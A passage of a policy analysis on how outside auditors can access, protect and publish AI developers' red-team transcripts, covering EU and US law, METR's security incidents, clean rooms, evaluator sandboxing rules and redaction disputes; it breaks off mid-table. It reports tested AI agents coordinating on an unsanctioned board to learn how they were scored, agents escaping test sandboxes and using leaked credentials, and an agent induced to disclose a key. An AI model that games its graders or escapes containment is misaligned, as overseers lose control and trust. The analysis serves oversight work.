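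Neither law does much to protect what the auditor reads. The state must consider cybersecurity lapses when it sets the procedures for suspending a verification organisation. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances, but the summary of the final version includes no such ban. Developers will probably keep relying on contracts to protect this information.

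Later in September, the governor asked for more in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). According to Mondaq, the order brought several deadlines forward to 2027 and called for expert recommendations on whether the state should place verification organisations inside AI companies. The recommendations came out in November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would get "sufficient access" to models and would have to give regulators unredacted findings. "Sufficient" is hardly more precise than the European "appropriate". Access to a model also does not include access to the developer's old test records unless the legislature adds them.

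Two other recommendations could matter more for red-team data. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that state officials, rather than developers, might choose which auditors carry out evaluations. The experts also want to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The chemist in the invented example could then report that her successful attacks had disappeared from the archive.

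None of this is law yet. Rob Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on December 7 and that both the outgoing and the incoming governor support the plan. California already requires audits in a narrower field. SB 1119, also signed in September, requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

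### The right of access in the FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give auditors the right of access that California's laws leave out. It divides companies into two groups based on their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years.

Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. The auditor would have access to all the records, systems and staff time it reasonably needed. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months.

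The access clauses do not name transcripts, but "records" plainly covers them. The clauses also limit access to what is "reasonably necessary", which suits red-team data because the auditor can justify a request by the claim it has to check. An auditor that needs to limit undetected grading errors to 1% can show that it needs about 300 transcripts, but it would have a harder time justifying a request for all 10,000.

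If a developer refused, the auditor couldn't take it to court. A licensed verifier could refer the refusal to the US Attorney General, or to the attorneys general of states that had opted in, who could seek a court order and a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. That would be a substantial expense for the smallest company in the upper group, which would earn about $4.6 million a day. A much larger company might be willing to pay the penalty, but paying wouldn't release it from a court order.

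The bill's security rules are less well suited to dangerous material. In the annual audit, the developer could require the auditor to read material on its premises and could forbid notes and copies, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. For licensed verifiers, however, the developer's security measures would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, with no mention of public safety. Read literally, the bill would let a developer insist on a clean room for a valuable algorithm but not for a weapons recipe with no commercial value. This looks like an oversight, and the Commerce Department could perhaps correct it in its licensing regulations.

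A licensed verifier would also have to keep the materials supporting each report for at least five years. If every six-monthly report rested on 400 transcripts, the verifier would hold 4,000 of them by the end of the fifth year. This requirement is hard to reconcile with a clean room that nothing may leave. The regulations could resolve the conflict by letting verifiers meet it with an encrypted deposit whose key is split among several holders.

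| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Who may evaluate | What they may see | Who protects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The AI Office, or experts appointed by the Commission | Any information needed to assess compliance, and the model itself | Officials and experts, under a legal duty of confidentiality |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Independent evaluators engaged by the developer | Whatever counts as "appropriate" | Mainly the parties, by contract |
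| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, with registration compulsory from 2029 | Registered auditors, some of them designated as verification organisations | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Mainly the parties, by contract |
| California's November recommendations | Not law | Licensed verifiers, possibly assigned by the state | "Sufficient" access to models | Not settled |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Bill | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Everything reasonably necessary | The developer, which may forbid notes and copies |
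| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Bill | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | The developer and the verifier, which keeps its supporting materials for five years |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since July 23, when it was introduced and referred to two committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, notes that Democrats will by then control the committee that holds it. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, is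 a Democrat, so someone may well introduce it again.

The federal bill could also conflict with California's plans. According to MLex (2026), the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new obligations on AI developers in areas including third-party audits. If it passed, California might be unable to go beyond the federal rules, and an auditor's access would then depend on how strictly the federal government enforced them. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override California's rules soon.

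Companies disagree about the bill. OpenAI endorsed mandatory outside reviews in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Others in the industry had objected in June to the audit and data-sharing duties in an earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress in October. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Without licensing, small specialist evaluators could start work sooner, but no public body would have checked whether they could keep dangerous transcripts secure.

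For now, the federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Under one of these, the White House accord that OpenAI cited when it announced its four assessors, signatories seem to have promised some form of outside assessment. A signatory that refused to show an auditor a transcript might be breaking that promise but would not be breaking the law, and the auditor could do little except publicise the refusal.

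### Material that no contract can unlock

A right to read an archive doesn't make it lawful to possess everything in it. The clearest case is child sexual abuse imagery. US federal law makes knowing possession a crime and has no general exception for safety testing, and British law treats realistic computer-generated images much like photographs. A developer therefore can't lawfully build an archive of such outputs to prove its filter works, and an auditor can't ask for one. The auditor can instead check how the developer screened its training data, whether the model refuses written requests, and whether the company reported any images it found to the authorities.

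This means nobody can safely test whether a model would produce such an image by trying to generate one. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this ability without committing an offence. But permission to run a test does not necessarily include permission to store the results, so a later auditor might still have to rely on the tester's written record.

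In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act restricts data about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment it comes into existence, no matter who wrote it. Lawyers call this principle "born secret". In theory, a chatbot's reply could be restricted even if no official had ever seen it. An auditor would then need a government clearance and an official need to know, and the developer might not be allowed to keep the transcript on its ordinary computers.

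A government tester makes more sense than a private one for such material. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to make the largest developers submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The department looks after the US nuclear arsenal and already has staff with the right clearances. The proposal would deal with the problem of possession for nuclear tests, but it would also put the department in charge of testing for risks that need no clearance.

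Export controls depend on the reader's nationality as well as the content. Under US rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign citizen who isn't a permanent resident can count as an export, even if both people are in the United States. An audit team might therefore need a licence before its British chemist could read a transcript that an American colleague could read without one. The controls do not cover published information, and most red-team transcripts contain nothing technical enough to be controlled.

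Under the US rules, transferring unclassified technical data does not count as an export if the data stays encrypted from end to end, the encryption meets a set standard, and nobody deliberately stores the data in certain countries. Giving a foreign reader the key so that she can read the data counts as releasing it. A developer could therefore probably deposit an encrypted archive with a foreign escrow agent and apply for a licence only when someone abroad needed to open a controlled transcript.

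### Arguments for and against compulsion

Courts and legislatures can compel developers to produce test records under existing law. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, and if the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand relevant transcripts. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, a power Democrats will hold in both chambers from January 3, 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). But lawyers and politicians usually use these powers after something has gone wrong, and they aren't trying to estimate how often a grader makes mistakes.

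The main argument for a standing right of access is that it removes the developer's veto. An auditor who depends on invitations has to consider whether the developer will invite them again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, CalMatters reported. A legal right would also cover developers that never invite auditors, which may be the ones that most need an audit.

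A right of access that only a government can use does little good if the government lacks the staff to use it. Stein and colleagues estimated very roughly that public bodies in places as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act would avoid much of that hiring by giving private auditors access and leaving enforcement to public officials.

Opponents of compulsion can point to the theft of 21.5 million people's background-check records from the US government's personnel agency, which the government disclosed in 2015. A government archive of attacks on every leading model would concentrate risk in the same way as an escrow agent serving several developers.

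The public may also be able to request what a government holds. The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports and supporting materials from the federal Freedom of Information Act when they are disclosed to the Commerce Department. The exemption does not expressly cover copies held by the US Attorney General or by the states, whose attorneys general could opt in to receive verifiers' reports. Other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, might still protect these copies. But each state has its own public-records law, and trade-secret rules are poorly suited to protecting a dangerous transcript with no commercial value. California addressed this in SB 53 by exempting from its public-records law the risk assessments and incident reports that developers send to the state.

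Access requirements may also lead developers to keep worse records. If anything a tester writes down can end up with a regulator or in a lawsuit, a cautious company may test less, write less down, or try to bring the testing under legal privilege. The access clauses in the FRONTIER Act don't mention privileged records. A duty to run and document the tests, like the one in Europe's AI Act, makes it harder to avoid creating a record, but it can't ensure that the record is candid.

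Most of these objections are to governments collecting the material, not to auditors reading it. A law could require the developer to admit an auditor and show it any transcript it reasonably needed, while the archive stayed where it was. Officials would receive the auditor's findings, which would identify each attack by its serial number and cryptographic fingerprint instead of its text. If officials doubted a finding, they could go and read the original. The FRONTIER Act is fairly close to this, since it would give officials access to supporting materials on request and would not require anyone to send them routinely. However, the five-year retention rule would still create a second archive at every verifier.

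## Enforcing access limits and containing leaks

A developer that gives an auditor 400 transcripts depends on the auditor's logins, laptops and habits to keep everyone else from reading them. In February 2026 METR described how it protects confidential material, and in August it disclosed two security incidents that had happened since. METR seems to be the only evaluator that has published both its rules and a frank account of how they failed.

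### One transcript and seven controls

Suppose transcript 4,017 in the example of the 10,000 attacks contains a chemical protocol that the auditor's chemist has to judge. Seven controls should protect the file from its arrival to its destruction. The table shows METR's version of each.

| Control | METR's version | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Staff can log in only with FIDO2, which uses a security key or a chip in the device | Programs log in with keys of their own, which a thief can copy |
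| Project permission | Only researchers assigned to an evaluation can see its transcripts | Someone files the transcript in the wrong place |
| Approved device | Most services accept logins only from devices that METR has approved | Someone works on a personal machine |
| Encrypted document | Certain sensitive files decrypt only on authorised devices | The reader can copy the text by hand |
| Logged view | Software checks the logs for signs of unauthorised access | The thief finishes before anyone reads the alert |
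| Export block | Staff have to mark a document explicitly before they can share it outside METR | The reader photographs the screen |
| Deletion | No published schedule | Old copies accumulate |

The first control uses a FIDO2 device, which is stronger than a password because people can be tricked into typing a password on a fake website. The device signs a random number together with the site's address, so a signature made for a fake site doesn't work on the real one. The fourth control relies on client-side encryption. The laptop scrambles the document before uploading it, so the cloud company stores only the scrambled version.

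Project permission matters most for red-team data. METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and puts the level at the start of document and channel names so nobody has to remember it. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. Each evaluation also gets its own secret copy of METR's analysis code, presumably because edits to a shared copy could reveal which model is being tested.

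Some leaks involve no files. METR warns its staff about thin walls, bets on public prediction markets, and calendar entries that appear on screens outside meeting rooms. Denying access can also reveal information. If four developers were about to release models and METR denied having access to three developers' models, a listener could guess that it had access to the fourth's. New employees therefore practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

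Alerts alone would not stop a fast theft. METR's system escalates any alert left unresolved for 12 hours, but a thief could copy all 400 transcripts, about 5 megabytes at 12,000 characters each, in under a second. A daily limit of 40 transcripts would help more. It would never slow the chemist down, because at 15 minutes each she could read at most 32 in an eight-hour day, but a thief with her login would need ten days to copy all 400.

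METR says its controls contributed to its SOC 2 Type I certification. In a Type I report, an accountant assesses whether an organisation had designed its controls suitably as of a particular date. Only a Type II report tests whether they worked over a period of months. METR's August disclosure provides some evidence of whether its controls worked in practice.

### The stolen key and the misfiled transcripts

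The disclosure presents a simplified version of METR's scheme, with four categories of data. The first is published data, and the second is unpublished results from public models. The third is transcripts that come from private models or include a model's hidden chain of thought. The fourth is business secrets, such as how a developer trains its models. METR keeps the third and fourth behind information barriers.

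In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud computer that also held a METR key for using public models. The researcher had an AI write the application, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login check. An attacker got one of the agents to disclose the key and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free.

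That is nearly $29,000 a day, but METR took a long time to notice. Its evaluations routinely use huge amounts of computing and produce many spurious errors, the key had no spending limit, and METR wasn't paying a bill that would have shown the jump. The strict login rules didn't help because the computer was outside METR's managed systems.

Project permission limited the damage. The researcher had no access to the third or fourth category, so the thief got a key only to models that anyone can pay to use. METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials and data on outside machines and added spending alerts where it can.

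The second incident cost less but is more worrying for anyone with a red-team archive. In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to access advanced models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database query tool through its public transcript viewer. The tool returned public data by default, but a bug allowed access to unpublished data. The database was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but METR had put some sensitive model outputs in it by mistake.

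METR shut down nearly all its public services after the warning, including this tool, then restored the tool a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found the bug and told METR, which paid a bounty. The attackers had briefly probed the tool before the shutdown. METR believes they read none of the sensitive outputs, because they would have had to find the bug, pick out the right transcripts and download them without triggering an error message. That is a reasonable inference from the logs, but METR could have been more certain if the transcripts had never been there.

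Even a sound classification scheme fails if data is filed in the wrong place. Access software applies the rules for the location where a file is stored and normally doesn't check what the file contains. If somebody puts a sensitive transcript in a database meant for public models, the software will apply that database's weaker rules without raising an alarm. Such mistakes are hard to avoid in any large collection. If a team misfiled one transcript in 200 on average, it would have about an 87% chance of misfiling at least one in a collection of 400. AI agents that write summaries and save working files create many more chances for the same mistake.

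METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, so a badly configured public tool should no longer be able to reach internal data. This reduces the exposure of a misfiled transcript but doesn't prevent misfiling. To prevent misfiling, the testing software could label each transcript with the model's codename when it creates the file, and the less protected databases could reject anything without a label for a public model. The auditor could also search its ordinary storage every night for files whose fingerprints match those of the 400 files. That would catch exact copies but miss excerpts and summaries, which have different fingerprints.

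### After a leak

METR responded to the stolen key in the usual order. It cut off the researcher's access, shut down the computer and kept a copy for investigation, replaced every credential on it, and alerted the developer whose key the attacker had used. An outside security firm then checked METR's findings.

These steps only stop further losses. What else the auditor and the developer should do depends on what leaked.

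| What leaked | What to do next | What they cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| A working attack | Warn every developer whose model is vulnerable, so that each can patch it | Misuse before the patch |
| Test questions or an answer key | Retire the test and write a new one | The loss of comparisons with earlier scores |
| A trade secret | Ask a court to forbid its use | What competitors have already learned |
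| Personal data | Tell the people affected | The loss of privacy |
| A usable weapons protocol | Alert the authorities and get public copies taken down | Almost everything |

Speed matters most when a working attack leaks, because developers may be able to patch their models before many people have used it. An auditor should therefore report a suspected leak without waiting to find out whether anyone read the file. The contract should also let the auditor warn other developers without first asking permission.

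### What clean rooms prevent and what they cost

In a clean room, auditors read the transcripts on a computer the developer provides, so the transcripts never enter the auditor's systems. The developer blocks email and removable drives, and may ask readers to leave their phones outside. Nobody can then misfile a transcript in the auditor's database or copy it to a personal cloud computer. The auditor has nothing to delete afterwards because the developer keeps the machine.

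A clean room can't stop people from remembering what they read. A short prompt such as P is easy to memorise, while a long protocol with exact quantities is much harder. So a clean room protects better against leaking a weapons recipe than against leaking a clever attack.

CNA reports that in a 2026 pilot review at OpenAI, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. CNA also reports that they gave the company a 61-page private report and agreed to publish only a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. Transluce will also use devices, infrastructure and workspace that OpenAI provides.

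The most obvious drawback of a clean room for auditors is that it limits their time with the data. They have to finish before they leave or ask for another visit, whereas auditors who keep a copy can return to a puzzling transcript a month later, or when a critic challenges their conclusion. The Hugging Face investigators left much of their reading to AI agents, and Mother Jones quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. With more time, the investigators could have checked more of it by hand.

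Auditors may also lose access to their usual tools. To run a second automated grader over the 9,900 reported failures, they have to install it on the developer's computer, where the developer can study it. Even an auditor allowed to bring its own tools, as Transluce is at OpenAI, might have to withhold its best ones to keep them secret.

A less visible drawback is that the developer, as the computer's owner, can record every file the auditor opens, every search and every draft. These records would show which transcripts had made the auditor suspicious. A fair compromise would be for the developer's security staff to hold the records, withhold them from the team under audit, and open them only if they suspected a leak.

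*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes two further measures companies have considered: having employees observe embedded teams at work, and forbidding evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer might catch someone photographing a screen, but would also make it harder for an employee to tell the auditor anything awkward.

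The ban on working for two companies at once is better suited to preventing auditors from carrying secrets to a rival, but it would delay audits where experts are scarce. If only 12 people were qualified to judge chemical protocols, and three developers each engaged four of them for four months, a fourth developer would have to wait. OpenAI already includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" in its rules for embedded assessors.

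If the auditor could read the list of attempts and most of the failed attacks at its own office, it would have more time on site for dangerous files such as transcript 4,017.

### The tested model as an intruder

Most of these controls assume the intruder is a person. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the intruders were AI agents taking a test. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Their main aim was to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

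Which files need the most protection depends on whether a person or a model might gain access to them. Someone who wants to make a weapon would look for harmful outputs and have little use for the scoring rules. For a model trained to get high scores, the scoring rules may be the most useful files in the archive. A scheme designed only for human readers would classify most of these rules as low risk, so they might be stored on a computer the model can reach.

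The auditor should keep grading rules and answer keys on a separate machine that the tested model can't read. The testing software should send finished transcripts to that machine. Logs should go to storage where software can add entries but not change or delete them, though this can't correct an entry that an agent falsified from the start.

Outside evaluators have had trouble containing models too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that its models had gone beyond the limits of tests run by two evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular. Irregular meant to keep its test offline but misconfigured it. The Institute deliberately allowed internet access but did not explicitly tell the agents what they could use it for. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

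Nobody reported the theft of test records in either case. But in the Institute's test, an OpenAI model used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. If an evaluator tests several companies' models, one company's agent could similarly find a credential that opens another company's transcripts in the evaluator's archive. METR's project permissions separate its researchers, and agents need the same separation, with different machines and credentials for each developer.

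The AI agents that an auditor uses to read transcripts also need limits. Because of the risk of prompt injection, each agent should have no internet access and see only one project's files. If the auditor used a commercial model from one of the developer's rivals, the transcripts would be sent to that rival's servers. Running an open-weight model on the auditor's own computers would avoid this, though the model might be worse at analyzing the transcripts.

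### Anthropic's conditions for outside evaluators

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after Claude models broke into real systems during such tests. It resumed them under new conditions, which it set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026). The conditions apply to every organisation that tests unreleased models with weakened cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic described them in August as best practices it had asked its partners to commit to, and in September as requirements partners must meet before running such tests.

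By default, the test has to run in a hardened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the evaluator must check this before every evaluation. The access keys for that service stay outside the sandbox, so an agent can't reach them and disclose them. This addresses the weakness in METR's March incident, where the agents ran on the same computer as the key.

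Before a test, the evaluator should have the model look for a way out of the sandbox, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The evaluator should also confirm that the task is possible, because agents given an impossible task often look for a solution outside the permitted limits.

Evaluators must tell the model what it may and may not do. For example, Anthropic wants them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second wording was false in the earlier incidents, which may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real. An instruction not to access the internet still applies if the sandbox turns out to be open.

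During the test, an automated monitor has to follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model exceeds its limits, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. Anthropic had previously relied too much on reviewing samples of transcripts afterwards. It admits that an earlier company-wide security effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those by third parties.

These are sensible rules for running a dangerous model, and Anthropic says it follows them internally, but they don't cover handling the records. They don't specify who at the evaluator may read the transcripts, how long it may keep them, or how soon it must report a leak. An evaluator could meet every condition and still put the transcripts in the wrong database. The monitor adds to the problem because it needs to read the model's reasoning and may keep a copy in its own logs.

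In its August 4 disclosure, OpenAI promised a similar review of isolation, credentials, monitoring, when to stop a test, and how quickly evaluators should report incidents.

### Contract claims and loss of access

A developer whose material has leaked can sue the auditor, but it would have to prove where the leak came from. That is difficult when its own staff and contractors have read the same file. One solution is to give each reader a slightly different copy. Software that varies the spacing in ten places, with two options for each, can produce 1,024 distinct versions. A photograph of the whole page would then identify the reader, but retyping the text would remove the spacing differences.

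A developer that sued an auditor over a leak might gain little even if it won. A small nonprofit auditor probably couldn't pay for the damage a working attack had caused, and payment wouldn't remove the attack from the internet. A lawsuit is most useful for trade secrets, because a court can order a competitor not to use them.

Cutting off an auditor's access is faster than going to court, but a developer could use a minor security lapse as an excuse to remove a critic. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", The Indian Express reported.

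The threat can have an effect even if developers never make it. METR and Redwood Research said they had considered the risk of deterring companies from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents. This influenced some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report, though they stood by its findings.

A contract could reduce this pressure by listing the breaches that justify cutting off access and treating the individual separately from the organisation. If the chemist photographed transcript 4,017, the developer could suspend her and admit a replacement while the two sides investigated. For smaller lapses, such as a revealing calendar entry, a record and a reminder should be enough. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, and encourages staff to report them. People are less likely to report a mistake if a first mistake could get them fired or end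 the audit.

METR's case suggests that an evaluator can admit mistakes and keep its access. Before publishing its August disclosure, METR showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes in response. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees much deeper access than before.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

Developers can also punish their own staff for what they share. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

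Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a longer version of the post, in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that talking to METR had been his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

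Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, and said he had never shared any.

OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In an October 9 statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described, and that it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

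OpenAI treats the details as a private employment matter, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee could give an auditor something it needed and still break a company rule. This risk is highest for someone in Korbak's position, whose job is to answer an auditor's questions. Before an audit starts, the developer should give its contact person a written list of what they may share, matching the classes of material in the auditor's contract. A record of what they did share would protect both the employee and the company in a dispute.

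Wang gave a different account, saying OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. If that is correct, the company is partly at fault, because removing access that people no longer need is a basic security task. METR periodically reviews its staff's permissions to catch any it has failed to remove.

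## Who reviews refusals and redactions

OpenAI has kept its detailed reasons for the three dismissals private, and a developer can also keep private what it withholds from an audit. The auditor may know only that something is missing, and the public may not know that anything was withheld.

Refusing access and redacting a report cause different problems. If a developer withholds ten of 300 sampled transcripts, the auditor has less evidence for a conclusion. If the auditor reads all 300 but the developer cuts the paragraph about the worst three from the report, the conclusion is just as well founded, but readers have less reason to believe it.

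Readers cannot always tell when something has been withheld or changed. According to a reader's summary of a footnote, posted under METR's announcement of its four-company risk report, companies could leave that exercise silently at any time, so the public would not have known if a fifth company had joined and dropped out. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They said that, apart from these edits, OpenAI's review removed nothing important to their conclusions. An auditor should be free to accept good suggestions, but readers who would notice a blacked-out passage and ask about it cannot see that a sentence has been softened.

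Sometimes the developer doesn't know what is missing either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on those models. The same setting also turned off logging. Anthropic's February risk report had left out these platforms because the company had not considered them a source of risk. Someone reviewing the report's redactions would not have found the gap, because the omitted platforms were never in the report to be redacted.

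### Anthropic's rules for its own reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has unusually detailed rules on redaction. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, applies to the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

Anthropic lists four grounds for cutting text from the public version: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The company can add others. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be very general.

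An external reviewer gets a nearly complete copy of the report. Anthropic may cut from that copy only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, such as a fact it could lose the right to keep confidential by sharing. It may not cut a passage merely because the passage is sensitive or might leak. It can divide the report among several reviewers as long as at least one reads each section. This suits specialists, but perhaps no outsider will read the whole argument and notice contradictions between sections.

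The reviewer then applies four tests to the redactions and publishes the results without revealing what Anthropic cut.

| Test | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did Anthropic cut, and how much? |
| Justification | Are the reasons it gave the public sound? |
| Balance | Do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency? |
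| Materiality | Does any cut matter to a point on which the reviewer disagrees with the report? |

Anthropic had already tried a simpler version for its *2025 pilot risk report*. METR and an internal stress-testing team read all the redacted text and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate.

The materiality test is too narrow because it covers only disagreements. The redacted information behind METR's agreement about Opus 4.1 in 2025 would not count as material, although readers could not check METR's conclusion without it. A better test would be whether readers could still judge the conclusion without the redacted passage.

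Anthropic uses almost exactly that question to decide when outside review is mandatory. A full review is required if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the cuts prevent readers of the public version from meaningfully assessing whether they agree with the report's conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February version by the AI governance research group GovAI, calls the first condition a very high bar.

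The second condition depends on the judgment of people connected with the company. Four parties can find that a report is significantly redacted: the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. As a further check, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version is misleading. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received it. Anthropic narrowed the group because the company is growing and some evidence is highly sensitive, but this leaves fewer people who could notice a bad redaction.

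The first condition may already hold, because Anthropic said in November that it had met a threshold that is part of the definition of "highly capable". Anthropic could still argue that no existing model qualifies, since it based that statement on its expectations of future models. Whether the condition holds will matter soon, because the last risk report came out on August 14 and the next is due by mid-February 2027.

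Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review, public or private, without either condition. The Next Web noted in August that the Trust had not done so. Anthropic still had METR review two chapters of the August report, but according to METR's list of updates, those reviews appeared about ten and twelve weeks after the report.

These rules entitle a reviewer to the whole risk report but not to the archive behind it. If Anthropic never put a damaging transcript into the report, it has no redaction to disclose. The reviewer can object that the report contains too little information to assess the risk. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering questions but does not promise to hand over the transcript.

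### The dispute of October 2026

Anthropic's policy covers the company's own reports. In October 2026, AI companies and evaluators were negotiating over who could cut an auditor's report.

The month before, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters.

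Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

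OpenAI's answer is less reassuring than it sounds, because a contract Reuters had seen barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a company also decides what counts as confidential, it can remove any passage by labeling it confidential, even without approval over the full text. Reuters' sources pointed out that the information companies most want to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

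The evaluators set out their position on September 18 in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 200 researchers had signed by October. They accepted redactions only if companies made them through a time-limited process and to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security and public safety. They also wanted direct access to company boards and protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

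The grounds in the letter are close to those in Anthropic's policy. The two sides disagreed less about what a company may protect than about who decides, how long the decision may take and whether the company can add grounds later.

Anthropic's position changed quickly. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had evolved by October 8, and on October 15 the company announced the arrangement that gives it no veto over METR's reports. CNA reported that METR can also publicly question any redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. Reuters didn't publish its story until that week, so the coverage can't explain the earlier change in the talks, although the reporters' questions might have contributed.

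OpenAI accepted a similar right to object in its November agreement with Apollo Research. According to Apollo's account, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them.

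Evaluators with enough standing to negotiate won the right to complain in public, but on the terms reported so far, neither METR nor Apollo can restore a passage that a company has cut. SecureBio, in Anthropic's lowest tier, still needs approval to publish.

### What each remedy can force

An auditor who objects to a refusal or redaction has several possible remedies, and the ones it can use fastest have the least force.

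| Remedy | What it can force | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
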